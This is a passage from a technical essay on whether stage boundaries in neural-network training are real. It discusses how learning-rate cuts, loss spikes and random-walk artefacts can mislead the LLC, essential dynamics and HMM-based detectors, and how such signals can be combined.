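A learning-rate cut can create a form in essential dynamics by removing jitter from the network's outputs. Removing the jitter can briefly move the outputs in a different direction from the slow learning before and after the cut, which bends the trajectory. The shorter steps alone would not create a form, because essential dynamics depends only on the trajectory's shape.

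### Why curvature depends on the learning rate

Full-batch gradient descent computes every step from the entire training set, so its gradients contain no sampling noise. For one weight w with the loss aw²/2, the curvature is a, and each step at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. At η = 0.01, a curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so w changes sign at every step but shrinks in magnitude. A curvature of 210 gives a factor of −1.1, so the magnitude grows without limit. The threshold is a = 2/η, which is 200 here.

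In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed that in real networks the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, then stays at or just above that level. The network does not diverge, and its loss keeps falling, though unevenly. Cutting the learning rate η from 0.01 to 0.005 therefore raises the level from 200 to 400 without the network learning any new skill. Cohen and colleagues tried a smaller cut at step 6,000, which raised the level from 200 to 300. The eigenvalue immediately started to climb and stopped when it reached the new level. A detector that looks for turning points in curvature would put a boundary at step 6,000.

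Most language models train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. The curvature that matters for stability is then the preconditioned curvature, which includes the same rescaling. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give its limit as

(2/η − γ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

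where γ is the weight decay and β₁ sets how long Adam averages past gradients. With β₁ = 0.9 and no weight decay, the limit is 38/η, so a cut from 0.01 to 0.005 raises it from 3,800 to 7,600. The ordinary Hessian eigenvalue has no such fixed level under Adam. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that it can keep rising while the preconditioned one stays at its limit. The two versions of the same statistic can therefore date a learning-rate cut differently.

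Curvature does not always rise all the way to the new limit after a learning-rate cut. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, trained language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they simulated training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, after compensating for negative curvature, and found the lowest learning rate at which the simulation diverged. Before a cut, this critical rate was usually within 10 per cent of the actual learning rate. In one run, they cut the learning rate to 60 per cent of its peak. If nothing else had changed, the critical rate would have been about 1.67 times the new learning rate. The median ratio after the cut was 1.3, which suggests that curvature rose part of the way, but the critical rate was not within 10 per cent of the actual rate at any later checkpoint.

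Whether training returns to the edge after a cut also depends on the peak learning rate. After cuts to 70 per cent, training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 later checkpoints when the peak rate was 0.008, and at none when it was 0.0005. Small batches can also keep training away from the edge, in which case the edge isn't limiting training and a cut can't relax that limit.

### Warmup and gradual decay

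Many schedules begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, shortened the warmup to 16 steps in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The loss plateaued near the end of the warmup at every peak learning rate they tried, and it spiked higher at higher rates. They explain that curvature is very high early in training and then falls, so a learning rate that is safe later is too large early on. A changepoint in the loss could therefore coincide with a change in curvature because the warmup was too short.

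Kalra and colleagues compared three measures of curvature under a learning-rate schedule with a warmup, a constant phase and a decay. The preconditioned curvature fell during the warmup, levelled off during the constant phase, and rose during the decay. The other two measures, which describe curvature in the direction of the weight update, followed similar trends. The three measures therefore agree on the schedule's boundaries. But they are closely related, so their agreement doesn't show that the LLC or essential dynamics would change at the same steps.

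Detectors can also agree on a boundary during a smooth learning-rate decay, even though there is no single event to date. In OLMo-2 7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, the learning rate rises for 2,000 steps and then declines slowly for the rest of pre-training. Kalra and colleagues find that curvature in the update direction drops early, then rises through the rest of pre-training and the shorter stage that follows. If the loss falls and curvature rises, both steadily, a changepoint procedure that fits a constant to each segment can put a spurious boundary halfway through both curves, as it did for the straight-line loss.

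### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden, large rise in the loss that soon subsides. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced spikes on the loss w²/2, whose curvature is always 1, so a change in the landscape cannot be the cause. As the gradients shrink, so does v, Adam's running average of their squares, and the effective learning rate, η/√v, grows. Spikes began when it reached about 38, as the formula for the stability limit predicts. When the gradients start growing again, v can respond too slowly, which keeps the steps too large for long enough to cause a spike instead of a brief oscillation.

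A change in batch size can have the same effect. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a method for adjusting the batch size during training, reports spikes when the batch size increases. The learning rate increases too, but v still reflects the old gradients for a few steps. All the spikes in that study subsided within a few steps, but others need intervention. During the training of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, engineers saw roughly 20 spikes. They handled each one by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch that had set it off.

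The optimizer can take much longer to recover than the loss. Suppose one gradient is 100 times its usual size and all later gradients are normal. With a common setting (β₂ = 0.999), v becomes 11 times as large and Adam's steps become 3.3 times shorter. They are still 9 per cent shorter than normal after about 3,900 steps. With β₂ = 0.95, which Cai and colleagues used in most of their runs, they get that close to normal after about 150 steps. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, would reduce the effect. No published comparison measures how long the LLC, essential dynamics and Hessian statistics each take to recover from the same spike.

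A short spike will usually fall between checkpoints. If each spike lasts five steps and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the chance that at least one of 20 spikes coincides with a checkpoint is about 10 per cent. A spike that does coincide with one can badly distort a comparison between detectors. If the loss is 3 at ten checkpoints and 5 at one in the middle, a changepoint procedure that fits constants will report a boundary on each side of the outlier with any penalty below 1.8. The LLC estimate at that checkpoint could fall by as much as 43 at the settings for Hoogland and colleagues' language model, because the sampler quickly finds weights with a much lower loss. A detector that looks for jumps in the LLC would then report the same two boundaries.

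If each detector also reports two real boundaries that don't match, the spike raises their F1 from 0 to 0.5. Rerunning both detectors without the outlying checkpoint would expose the problem. Replacing each value with the median of itself and its two neighbours would also work, but a Gaussian smoother would spread the outlier over more checkpoints.

### Slingshots and real changes in accuracy

Some loss spikes accompany a real change in what a network can do. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak and Littwin, 2022) describes networks that alternate between stable and unstable training long after they have fitted their training examples. The norm of the last layer's weights cycles along with this alternation. Without weight decay or other explicit regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of these cycles, called slingshots.

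*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the spikes to rounding errors. A classifier gives each answer a score, and training widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the gap exceeds about 16, the computer rounds the gradient for the correct answer to zero. The gradients for the wrong answers remain, and these one-sided updates make the average weights and features of the last layer grow. Eventually the gap for some examples shrinks below 16 again, and the gradient for the correct answer is no longer rounded to zero. Adam's v has become tiny by then, so the update is about 40 times its usual size and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removes the spikes.

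On modular division, test accuracy steps up with each spike and eventually reaches 100 per cent. Ignoring every boundary near a spike would therefore discard boundaries that mark real improvements. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes help by pushing the network into a different region of the loss landscape. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) suggests that they help by restoring the missing gradients, and cites earlier evidence that networks can grok without slingshots. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic would not show which explanation is right, because it removes both the rounding error and the spikes.

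A spike in a language model is also not necessarily a slingshot. Liu and colleagues found no slingshots in an image classifier trained on small batches, because some examples always kept their gradients. In their language model, computing the loss in 64-bit precision made the scores grow faster, not slower.

### Testing whether the event caused the boundary

Branching the run is the most direct way to test whether a learning-rate cut caused a boundary. The researcher starts two copies from a checkpoint just before the cut, gives both the same batches, and cuts the learning rate in only one. The copies need Adam's running averages as well as the weights, because resetting those averages could disturb training. If a boundary appears in both branches at the same step, the cut didn't cause it. If it appears only in the branch with the cut, the cut was necessary for the boundary, but the network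 may still have learned something that the higher learning rate had prevented. A probe for the suspected skill can help show whether it did.

Another control is to move the event and see whether the boundary moves with it. Cai and colleagues' experiments show what to look for, although they were not testing stage detectors. They spread the decay over 3,000, 5,000 or 8,000 steps, and training left the edge of stability at a time roughly proportional to the decay's length.

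Changing the learning-rate schedule can also move a real transition, because it changes how fast the network learns. For example, if the network acquires a skill when its cumulative learning rate reaches 110, halving the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.005 before that point delays the skill.

| Step of the cut | Boundary caused by the cut, 200 steps later | Boundary caused by the skill |
|---|---|---|
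| 8,000 | 8,200 | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 12,000 |
| 12,000 | 12,200 | 11,000 |

Delaying the learning-rate cut makes the boundary it causes appear later, but it makes the skill appear earlier. Because both move, we can't attribute a boundary to the schedule just because it moves with the cut. It also has to stay about the same distance from the cut.

To test whether a loss spike caused a boundary, a researcher can replay training from an earlier checkpoint without the batch that triggered the spike, as the PaLM engineers did, and then replay it with the batch included. The second replay should reproduce the spike. If only that replay has a spike but both have the boundary, the spike didn't cause the boundary.

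When replays take too much compute, researchers can leave out boundaries near scheduled events. These include changes in batch size, since Zhou and colleagues find that increasing the batch size has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The excluded stretch should be long enough for the slowest signal to recover, and the chance baseline should cover only the rest of the run. This doesn't work when the learning rate decays gradually, because no stretch is unaffected.

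### Published comparisons with a changing learning rate

Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model with a constant learning rate, so a learning-rate change can't explain why both of the model's forms fall close to LLC boundaries. A loss spike could, in principle, explain this.

In their regression model, the learning rate peaked at step 250,000. The nearest boundary from either detector is 70,000 steps away, so the switch from rising to falling didn't produce a match. The gradual changes in learning rate before and after the peak are harder to rule out as a cause. If the learning rate fell linearly to zero, it was at 72 per cent of its peak by step 320,000, where the LLC curve changes direction. A run with a constant learning rate would test whether the schedule caused that boundary, but repeating the run with other seeds wouldn't, because every seed has the same schedule. Essential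 dynamics has no form near step 320,000, so if the schedule did cause the LLC boundary there, it made the two detectors agree less.

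## Does agreement between detectors show that a stage is real?

A stage boundary is real in a weak sense if the network changed how it works at that point in one training run. It is real in a stronger sense if networks of the same kind regularly go through the same change. The usual argument for either claim is triangulation:

1. The detectors measure different things.
2. Their errors are independent, so a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from another no more likely.
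3. Their boundaries coincide more often than chance allows.
4. The best explanation is therefore a change in the network to which all of them responded.

Hoogland and colleagues argue this way when they find boundaries with the LLC, then treat a form near the end of a stage as further evidence that the boundary is correct. The first premise mostly holds, because the LLC describes the loss around one checkpoint, while essential dynamics compares outputs across many. The third premise is weak for the regression model, as the earlier calculations showed. It is somewhat stronger for the language model, where two random dates would match the LLC boundaries within 0.1 decades about 6 per cent of the time.

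The argument also needs a rule for what counts as disagreement. The regression model's form at step 168,900 is far from any main LLC boundary, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest it marks a possible substage. If a form near a boundary confirms the boundary and a form elsewhere reveals a new stage, no result can count against either detector. A researcher can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many unmatched forms would count as disagreement.

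### How independent are the signals?

The LLC formula subtracts the checkpoint's loss, so an error in that loss affects both the LLC curve and the loss curve. Essential dynamics does not use the loss directly, but both are computed from the network's outputs.

The link is closer in the regression model, where the loss is the mean squared error. This is proportional to the squared distance between the network's outputs and the correct answers. If essential dynamics uses the same inputs, the loss measures the distance from the output trajectory to a fixed point. Hoogland and colleagues show that the outputs follow a sphere around that point exactly when the weights follow a contour of the loss. So by algebra alone, when the loss is flat, the outputs stay about the same distance from that point.

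In their revised paper, Hoogland and colleagues note that the regression boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss. These are two of the three boundaries they consider confirmed by the forms, so those matches may only repeat evidence from the loss. This is less likely for the language model's two matches, because its loss has no clear plateaus.

All the signals also come from the same training run and usually the same checkpoints, and researchers often smooth them in similar ways. Using several kinds of signal, as Aljaafari and colleagues do, helps only if the signals' errors have different sources. Two of their signals, intrinsic dimension and probe scores, depend on the network's activations, so an oddity in one checkpoint's activations can affect both.

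### What dependence does to the odds

Suppose a detector fires at 80 per cent of real boundaries and at 20 per cent of other candidate points. It is four times as likely to fire at a real boundary, so one detection multiplies the odds that the boundary is real by 4. Three independent detections multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the detectors always give the same answer, three detections still multiply the odds by only 4.

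The table also covers cases in between, where the three detectors give one shared answer some of the time and independent answers otherwise. The last column starts from odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5 per cent.

| How often the answer is shared | Multiplier when all three fire | Probability that the boundary is real |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 64 | 76% |
| 10% of cases | 20 | 50% |
| 50% of cases | 6.3 | 24% |
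| Always | 4 | 17% |

Agreement between detectors is much weaker evidence of a real boundary if they share even a few of their answers. Three independent detectors all report a false boundary only 0.8 per cent of the time, but sharing answers in 10 per cent of cases raises this to 2.7 per cent. When they share half their answers, two detections multiply the odds that the boundary is real by 6.0, and a third adds almost nothing.

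The kind of error that the detectors share matters even more. If they always miss the same real boundaries but raise false alarms independently, three detections multiply the odds that a boundary is real by 0.8/0.008, or 100. If they miss boundaries independently but share every false alarm, the multiplier is 0.512/0.2, or 2.6, which is lower than for a single detection. Agreement between two detectors that both miss slow changes is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between two that both respond to noise in the loss. Loss spikes and learning-rate cuts are especially harmful because they cause shared false alarms.

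For continuous signals, a common summary is the effective number of independent signals:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

where N is the number of signals and r is the mean correlation between their errors, assuming that the errors are equally large. Five signals with a mean correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more signals with the same correlation can never raise the total above 1/0.6, or 1.7. The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise, so it gives only a rough guide to yes-or-no detections.

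The correlation must be measured between the detectors' errors rather than their curves, because two excellent detectors will have highly correlated curves when both respond to the same real changes, and two steadily rising curves will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Estimating the errors requires a testbed where the true transitions are known. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* has such testbeds, and notes that researchers have largely studied these measures in isolation. If the errors of its 53 measures had a mean correlation of only 0.2, they would be equivalent to fewer than five independent measures.

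### Could a random walk produce the forms?

A random walk, which moves in a random direction at each step, has no stages, yet its component scores oscillate, as noted earlier. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the exact shape of these waves. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the score on component k at step t of n is proportional to

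cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). Each score therefore turns at fixed fractions of the run.

| Component | Turns in a random walk | Variance share, random walk | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Halfway | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3 | One third and two thirds | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The variance shares of the language model's trajectory are very close to those of a random walk, so the trajectory could be one, though other smooth trajectories could have similar shares. Hoogland and colleagues make the same comparison for the model's positional embedding (the weights that represent each token's position). Its components also trace wave-like curves, but by step 6,400 the first accounts for 94.2 per cent of the variance, far above the 61 per cent expected from a random walk.

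Real training can resemble a random walk in other ways too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that their trajectories in the middle of training strongly resembled a random walk. Essential dynamics uses outputs rather than weights, and outputs may behave differently.

The cosine formula explains why a turn in one projection is poor evidence of a stage. A form is harder to produce by accident. If γ is a component score and q is the form's coordinate on that component, the definition requires the first three derivatives of (γ − q)² to be zero. The first two of these conditions are

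(γ − q)γ′ = 0 and (γ′)² + (γ − q)γ″ = 0

The first condition gives γ′ = 0 when γ differs from q, and the second gives it when γ equals q, so all three scores must stop changing at the same moment. In a random walk, the first score never stops changing between the start and the end, so an ideal random walk has no exact form inside the run.

But the published forms are only approximate. Hoogland and colleagues compare a score with the form's coordinate only where the score has no turning point nearby. They do this for the first score at both of the language model's forms, so that score was probably still changing there. A rule loose enough to accept these forms might also accept some features of a random walk. Halfway through an ideal walk, two of the three projections have a vertex and the third is momentarily straight, which is close to the pattern the detector is designed to find.

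The random-walk result weakens the evidence from forms but doesn't refute it. Hoogland and colleagues plot a simulated walk beside their real scores and point out that the real scores look like waves only during some stages. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Two further tests could be run without training new models.

One way to tell a real change from a random walk is to repeat the analysis on a shorter part of the run. If the analysis covered 30,000 steps instead of 50,000, the halfway turn of a random walk would move from step 25,000 to step 15,000. A form that marks a real change at step 17,700 should stay there.

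The other test builds artificial trajectories from the real one by taking the change in outputs between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, reversing the direction of a random half of these changes, and adding them up again. This keeps the size of every step but removes any consistent direction. Running the same form-finding rule on many such trajectories would show how often it finds forms where no stages exist. The step sizes matter because shrinking steps move the turns. If the step size falls smoothly by a factor of ten over the run, the turn in the second component comes about 27 per cent of the way through instead of halfway. A comparison with a constant-step walk could therefore miss an artefact early in training.

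The content of the forms provides evidence that doesn't depend on their dates. Because a form is a set of outputs, Hoogland and colleagues could check where in the text its values were extreme. For the form at step 7,000, the highest values mostly come just before a new word. This adds little evidence, because the first principal component has a similar pattern. For the form at step 17,700, extreme values often occur where the text repeats an earlier pair of tokens, which is what induction heads predict. The second principal component doesn't match this pattern in the same way. The form also comes just after the stage in which the induction heads develop. A random walk wouldn't be expected to favour repeated text, so the pattern is better evidence for a link with induction than the date alone.

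### What replication adds

Retraining with different starting weights and data order tests whether a boundary was an accident of one run. Hoogland and colleagues trained five language models and five regression models. The LLC showed the first four stages in every language model and all five stages in every regression model. This is much stronger evidence that the stages recur than a second detector on a single run would be.

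But the runs still share an architecture, a learning-rate schedule, a dating rule and the settings of the LLC estimator, so an artefact of any of these can appear in every run. Hoogland and colleagues also give the LLC sampler the same sequence of batches and random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the LLC curve smoother. If they reused that sequence across training runs too, an error it caused could recur in all five runs.

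Hoogland and colleagues tabulate form dates from only one run in each setting, so replicating the LLC boundaries in other runs doesn't show that the forms still agree with them. Repeating the comparison on those runs would show whether the form moves when the LLC boundary does. The revised paper leaves out essential dynamics and instead compares the stages with changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure. Hoogland and colleagues looked for these changes after dividing training into stages, and a long enough search could find some change in almost any stretch of training. But they found no significant change in the last stage of either model, so their search did not simply confirm every stage.

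### What an intervention adds

Another correlated signal adds little information to the existing ones. An intervention can distinguish between explanations that fit those signals equally well. Suppose that removing a transition makes a boundary disappear 90 per cent of the time if the transition caused it, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If the boundary disappears, the odds that the transition caused it are multiplied by 9. In the example with half the answers shared, a third detector raised the multiplier only from 6.0 to 6.3.

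The simplest interventions change a saved checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues set the language model's positional embedding to zero and measured the loss at 13 positions in the text. This made almost no difference before the boundary at step 900 but made predictions worse afterwards, so the model had started to use position. Comparing two losses from the same checkpoint also cancels much of their shared noise. The experiment shows that the model's computation changed around step 900, but not that this change produced the LLC plateau.

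Intervening on training would test that link. Howe's experiments, described earlier, included networks that could not acquire induction because their training data contained no repetition. Running the LLC and essential dynamics on such networks would show whether the boundary attributed to induction still appears. If it does, it must have another cause. The link becomes much more convincing if that boundary disappears while the earlier ones stay in place.

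A researcher could also delay the transition by leaving repetition out of the data until step 20,000. A boundary that marks induction should then move by about as many steps as the rise in the prefix-matching score. The switch in data would disturb the loss, so the experiment needs a control, such as a one-layer network that receives the same data but cannot form an induction circuit. Boundaries that appear at the switch in both networks come from the new data rather than from induction.

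These experiments would show that acquiring a skill changes the LLC, but not that a change in the LLC causes the network to acquire the skill. The revised paper has "drives" in its title, but Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work. Testing the causal claim would require a way to change the degeneracy of the loss landscape without directly changing what the network learns.

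### How to interpret disagreement

It is also evidence when a detector reports no boundary. The detector in the earlier example reports nothing at 20 per cent of real boundaries and at 80 per cent of other points, so the lack of a report divides the odds of a real boundary by 4, which exactly cancels one independent detection. But if a detector can't register the kind of change in question, it is equally likely to report nothing whether or not the change happened, so the odds stay the same. Circuit rank during initial learning in the list-sorting study is an example.

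The language model's boundary at step 900 has no matching form, but it is probably real, since the model's predictions and its use of position both change around then. The best explanation for the disagreement is that essential dynamics missed the boundary. Requiring every detector to agree would have excluded it, even though it is one of the better-supported boundaries.

The regression boundary at step 320,000 is harder to judge. It has no matching form, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the model during the stage that follows. In the run they analyse most closely, the LLC rises by only 3.56 after the boundary, which is less than the standard deviation of estimates with different seeds (4.2, averaged over training). But the same stage appears in all five runs. Sampling noise could explain this if the runs share the sampler's random sequence, and the falling learning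 rate could explain it in any case. It could also be a real change that only the LLC detects. Estimating the LLC again with new sampler noise would test the first explanation, and the constant-rate run suggested earlier would test the second. If the boundary still appeared in both tests, the case for a real change that essential dynamics misses would be much stronger.

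## Can several signals be combined into one set of boundaries?

When detectors disagree, a researcher who wants to compare training runs still needs one list of stage boundaries. One option is to date the boundaries in each signal separately and combine the dates by vote. Another is to run changepoint detection on all the signals together, and a third is to fit one hidden Markov model (HMM) to all of them.

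### Three dates for one transition

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, one every 100 steps, and three signals place the same transition at steps 900, 1,000 and 1,400. Each signal jumps cleanly from a low value to a high one at the step given for it.

A vote groups dates that lie within a tolerance window of each other, keeps the groups that include enough detectors, and reports each group's median. With a window of 0.1 decades, steps 900 and 1,000 form a group without 1,400, so a two-thirds majority gives a boundary at step 950 and a unanimity rule gives none. With a window of 0.2 decades, all three dates form a group and the boundary is at step 1,000. With a window of 0.15 decades, the result depends on the grouping rule, because 1,000 is within the window of both other dates but 900 and 1,400 are too far apart. The mean of the three dates is step 1,100, where no signal changed.

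Joint changepoint detection finds one set of boundaries for all the signals. It first standardises each signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a signal measured in thousands doesn't outweigh one measured in hundredths. It then applies the same penalised procedure as for the loss, except that each cut splits every signal at the same point and the misfit is summed over all of them.

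| Penalty | Boundaries in the example |
|---|---|
| Above 44.9 | None |
| 11.9 to 44.9 | 1,000 |
| 3.2 to 11.9 | 900 and 1,400 |
| Below 3.2 | 900, 1,000 and 1,400 |

A single cut falls at the middle date. With a lower penalty, the third signal's delay is counted as an extra stage, although the network went through only one transition.

In a joint HMM, each state has a mean for every signal. With two states and the same spread for every signal, the boundary is again at step 1,000, when two of the three signals have jumped. But an HMM gives more weight to signals that fluctuate less. If the third signal's spread is half that of the others, its squared distance from each mean counts four times as much, and the boundary moves to step 1,400.

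A joint HMM can also use information that an average loses. In the earlier example of a network learning addition in two languages, an HMM fitted to the average accuracy could hardly distinguish transitions at steps 10,000 and 12,000 from simultaneous ones. An HMM that receives the two accuracies separately, and whose states have means of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), places its boundaries at exactly 10,000 and 12,000. If both accuracies change at the same time, the middle state never fits better than both of the others, so even a small penalty for switching states makes the HMM skip it.

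### Correcting a known lead

Suppose the third signal was about 400 steps late in earlier runs. Subtracting that delay from its date makes the three dates 900, 1,000 and 1,000, which are within 0.1 decades of each other and have a mean of 967. For a joint fit, the researcher would shift the whole third curve 400 steps earlier.

Without the correction, the mean depends on which detectors report a date. It is step 1,100 with all three, but step 950 in a run where the third detector misses the transition. The transition would seem to happen 150 steps earlier in that run, even if the network learned at the same time in both runs. After the correction, losing the third date moves the mean by only 17 steps.

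The delay has to be estimated from other runs, because estimating it from the same three dates would make them agree automatically. It may also be proportional to the training step, in which case a 40 per cent delay would be 400 steps for a transition at step 1,000 but 4,000 steps for one at step 10,000. The correction only aligns the dates with a reference, here the second signal's date, which may itself be early or late.

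### One HMM for many weight statistics

In the best-known joint method, Hu and colleagues (2023) computed 14 metrics from the weights at every checkpoint. Nine describe how the weights are spread out: the L1 norm (based on absolute values), the L2 norm (based on squares), the ratio of the two, and the mean, median and variance of the weights and of the biases. The other five describe the weight matrices: the trace, the largest singular value, the ratio of those two, and the mean and variance of the singular values. None of the metrics uses the loss or the network's outputs.

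For most tasks, they trained 40 networks with different random seeds and standardised each metric within each run. They then fitted one HMM to 80 per cent of the runs and used the Bayesian information criterion on the rest to choose the number of states. Pooling gives the runs a shared set of states, so their paths can be compared. They chose six states for modular addition and five for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

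In modular addition, every run started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went straight from state 1 to state 3, and their L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Some slower runs went through state 2 first, where the norm had fallen by only 0.59. Others went through state 5, where it had fallen by 2.08, and then state 2. Hu and colleagues call states 2 and 5 detours because some runs skip them and the runs that spend more time in them converge later. They use this to describe completed runs, not to forecast convergence.

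They also changed how stable training was. On CIFAR-100, all 40 runs followed the same path, and the time spent in each state explained only 9 per cent of the variation in convergence time. When they removed batch normalisation and residual connections, two design features that stabilise training, the path forked. Runs on the fast branch converged after 3,530 steps on average and runs on the slow branch after 7,260, and time in each state explained about 90 per cent of the variation. In modular addition, adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches made the network converge about 30 times faster and removed the detours.

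The states distinguish fast runs from slow ones well, but their boundaries don't coincide with the best-known transitions in grokking. In modular addition, the network memorises its training examples during state 1. In the stabilised version, it memorises them during state 0 and generalises during state 2.

The joint HMM can nevertheless find differences that the loss doesn't show. The average weight initially fell in two of five published training runs of the language model BERT and rose in the other three. The HMM assigned the two groups to different states, while the loss fell at roughly the same rate in all five.

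### Applying the method to Pythia

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method to 50 Pythia runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. They used five states throughout to make the sizes comparable. The table gives the average dates of the four transitions between states, in thousands of steps.

| Parameters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
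| 14 million | 5 | 38 | 72 | 108 |
| 31 million | 7 | 42 | 69 | 104 |
| 70 million | 6 | 28 | 58 | 94 |
| 160 million | 2 | 18 | 61 | 100 |
| 410 million, without two outlier runs | 18 | 35 | 73 | 114 |

Their text places the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which contradicts these dates.

In the smallest model, the final four states span 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. An HMM would also divide a steady drift into equal parts, so these boundaries may not mark distinct events. The checkpoint spacing also makes late boundaries more likely, since only 11 of the 154 checkpoints come before step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the models begin to give non-random answers around that step, which is also about when induction heads form. None of the average transitions falls at step 1,000, although the first one in the 160-million-parameter model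 comes at the next checkpoint.

The states were more useful for finding abnormal runs. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes and finished with poor accuracy. Both entered state 2 too early, never reached state 3 and later returned to an earlier state. Their sequences of states differed from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell.

Van der Wal and colleagues also took HMMs fitted to smaller models and applied them to the 410-million-parameter runs. The time spent in each state explained 96 or 97 per cent of the variation in final accuracy with the HMMs from the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models, but only 18 per cent with the HMM from the smallest model. The high figures are less impressive than they look, because the regression has only ten runs and the two outliers account for most of the variation. With five states, the regression would explain about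 44 per cent of the variation on average even if the final scores were random. The prediction also failed on partial runs until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps were complete.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* used a joint HMM to compare models trained on the same text in different orders. It found that models spent longer in one middle state when the text was sorted by word frequency, and longer in the next state when it was sorted by age of acquisition or verb variety. Sorting also changed when the models saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages, so the longer stays may be due to the type of text rather than its difficulty.

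### Choosing checkpoints from two signals

A simpler way to combine signals uses two plots and no joint model. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared language models at a few important checkpoints using crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features from the activations of several checkpoints. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so they had to choose the checkpoints carefully.

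One group of researchers plotted each model's accuracy at matching verbs with their subjects, and the similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints. They then picked checkpoints where either plot seemed to show a change, plus the final one.

| Model | Checkpoints chosen (training tokens) |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
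| BLOOM 1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and the activations changed a lot over the same period. In OLMo, accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until 3 trillion. Accuracy alone would not have shown this later change.

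The crosscoders give some evidence that such late changes matter. In Pythia, several features affected verb agreement at 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion, although accuracy was similar at both. One of these features, which responds to prepositions, had 99 per cent of its measured effect at the last of the three checkpoints. The network therefore changed between those two points, but the comparison does not show when. Bayazit and colleagues give no numerical rule for choosing checkpoints and acknowledge that the choice can influence their conclusions. Their method is adequate for deciding where to look, but another researcher could choose different checkpoints from the same plots.

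### How combining signals can go wrong

Near-duplicate signals can outweigh an informative one. In the example with three dates, if the procedure may make only one cut, adding an exact copy of the third signal moves the joint changepoint from step 1,000 to step 1,400, even though the copy contains no new information. Several of the 14 weight metrics are near-duplicates. For instance, when the average weight is near zero, the variance of the weights depends almost entirely on their squares, as the L2 norm does.

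Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are related and recommend using a variety. An HMM can discount fluctuations that signals share if it also estimates how each pair varies together, but with 14 signals this requires estimating 105 numbers per state instead of 14. A simpler solution is to give each group of related signals, such as weight statistics, activations or outputs, one vote.

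Standardising can cause the opposite problem by amplifying signals that contain only noise. A signal that varies by 0.001 around a constant gets the same variance as one that rises by 10. Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints, and a penalty of 10 works well for one standardised signal with a clean jump, where cutting at the jump lowers the misfit by about 100. If a researcher adds 19 signals of pure noise and raises the penalty in proportion, to 200, the same cut lowers the total misfit by only about 119, so the procedure no longer reports the boundary. Dividing each signal by its typical change between neighbouring checkpoints, instead of by its overall standard deviation, would keep the jump large compared with the noise.

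A majority vote also discards boundaries that only one detector can find. In the OLMo runs, requiring both accuracy and activations to change would exclude the changes after 33 billion tokens. It is safer to publish every boundary and record which signals support it and which could have responded to that kind of change.

Researchers can also create a consensus by choosing signals that agree. Aljaafari and colleagues originally expected four signs of the transition, including a fall in mutual information. They later left mutual information out of their core results because it was volatile and didn't consistently align with the other signals. Volatility is a good reason to exclude a signal, but excluding one because it disagrees makes the remaining signals look more consistent than the full set was.

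### Testing a combination on new runs

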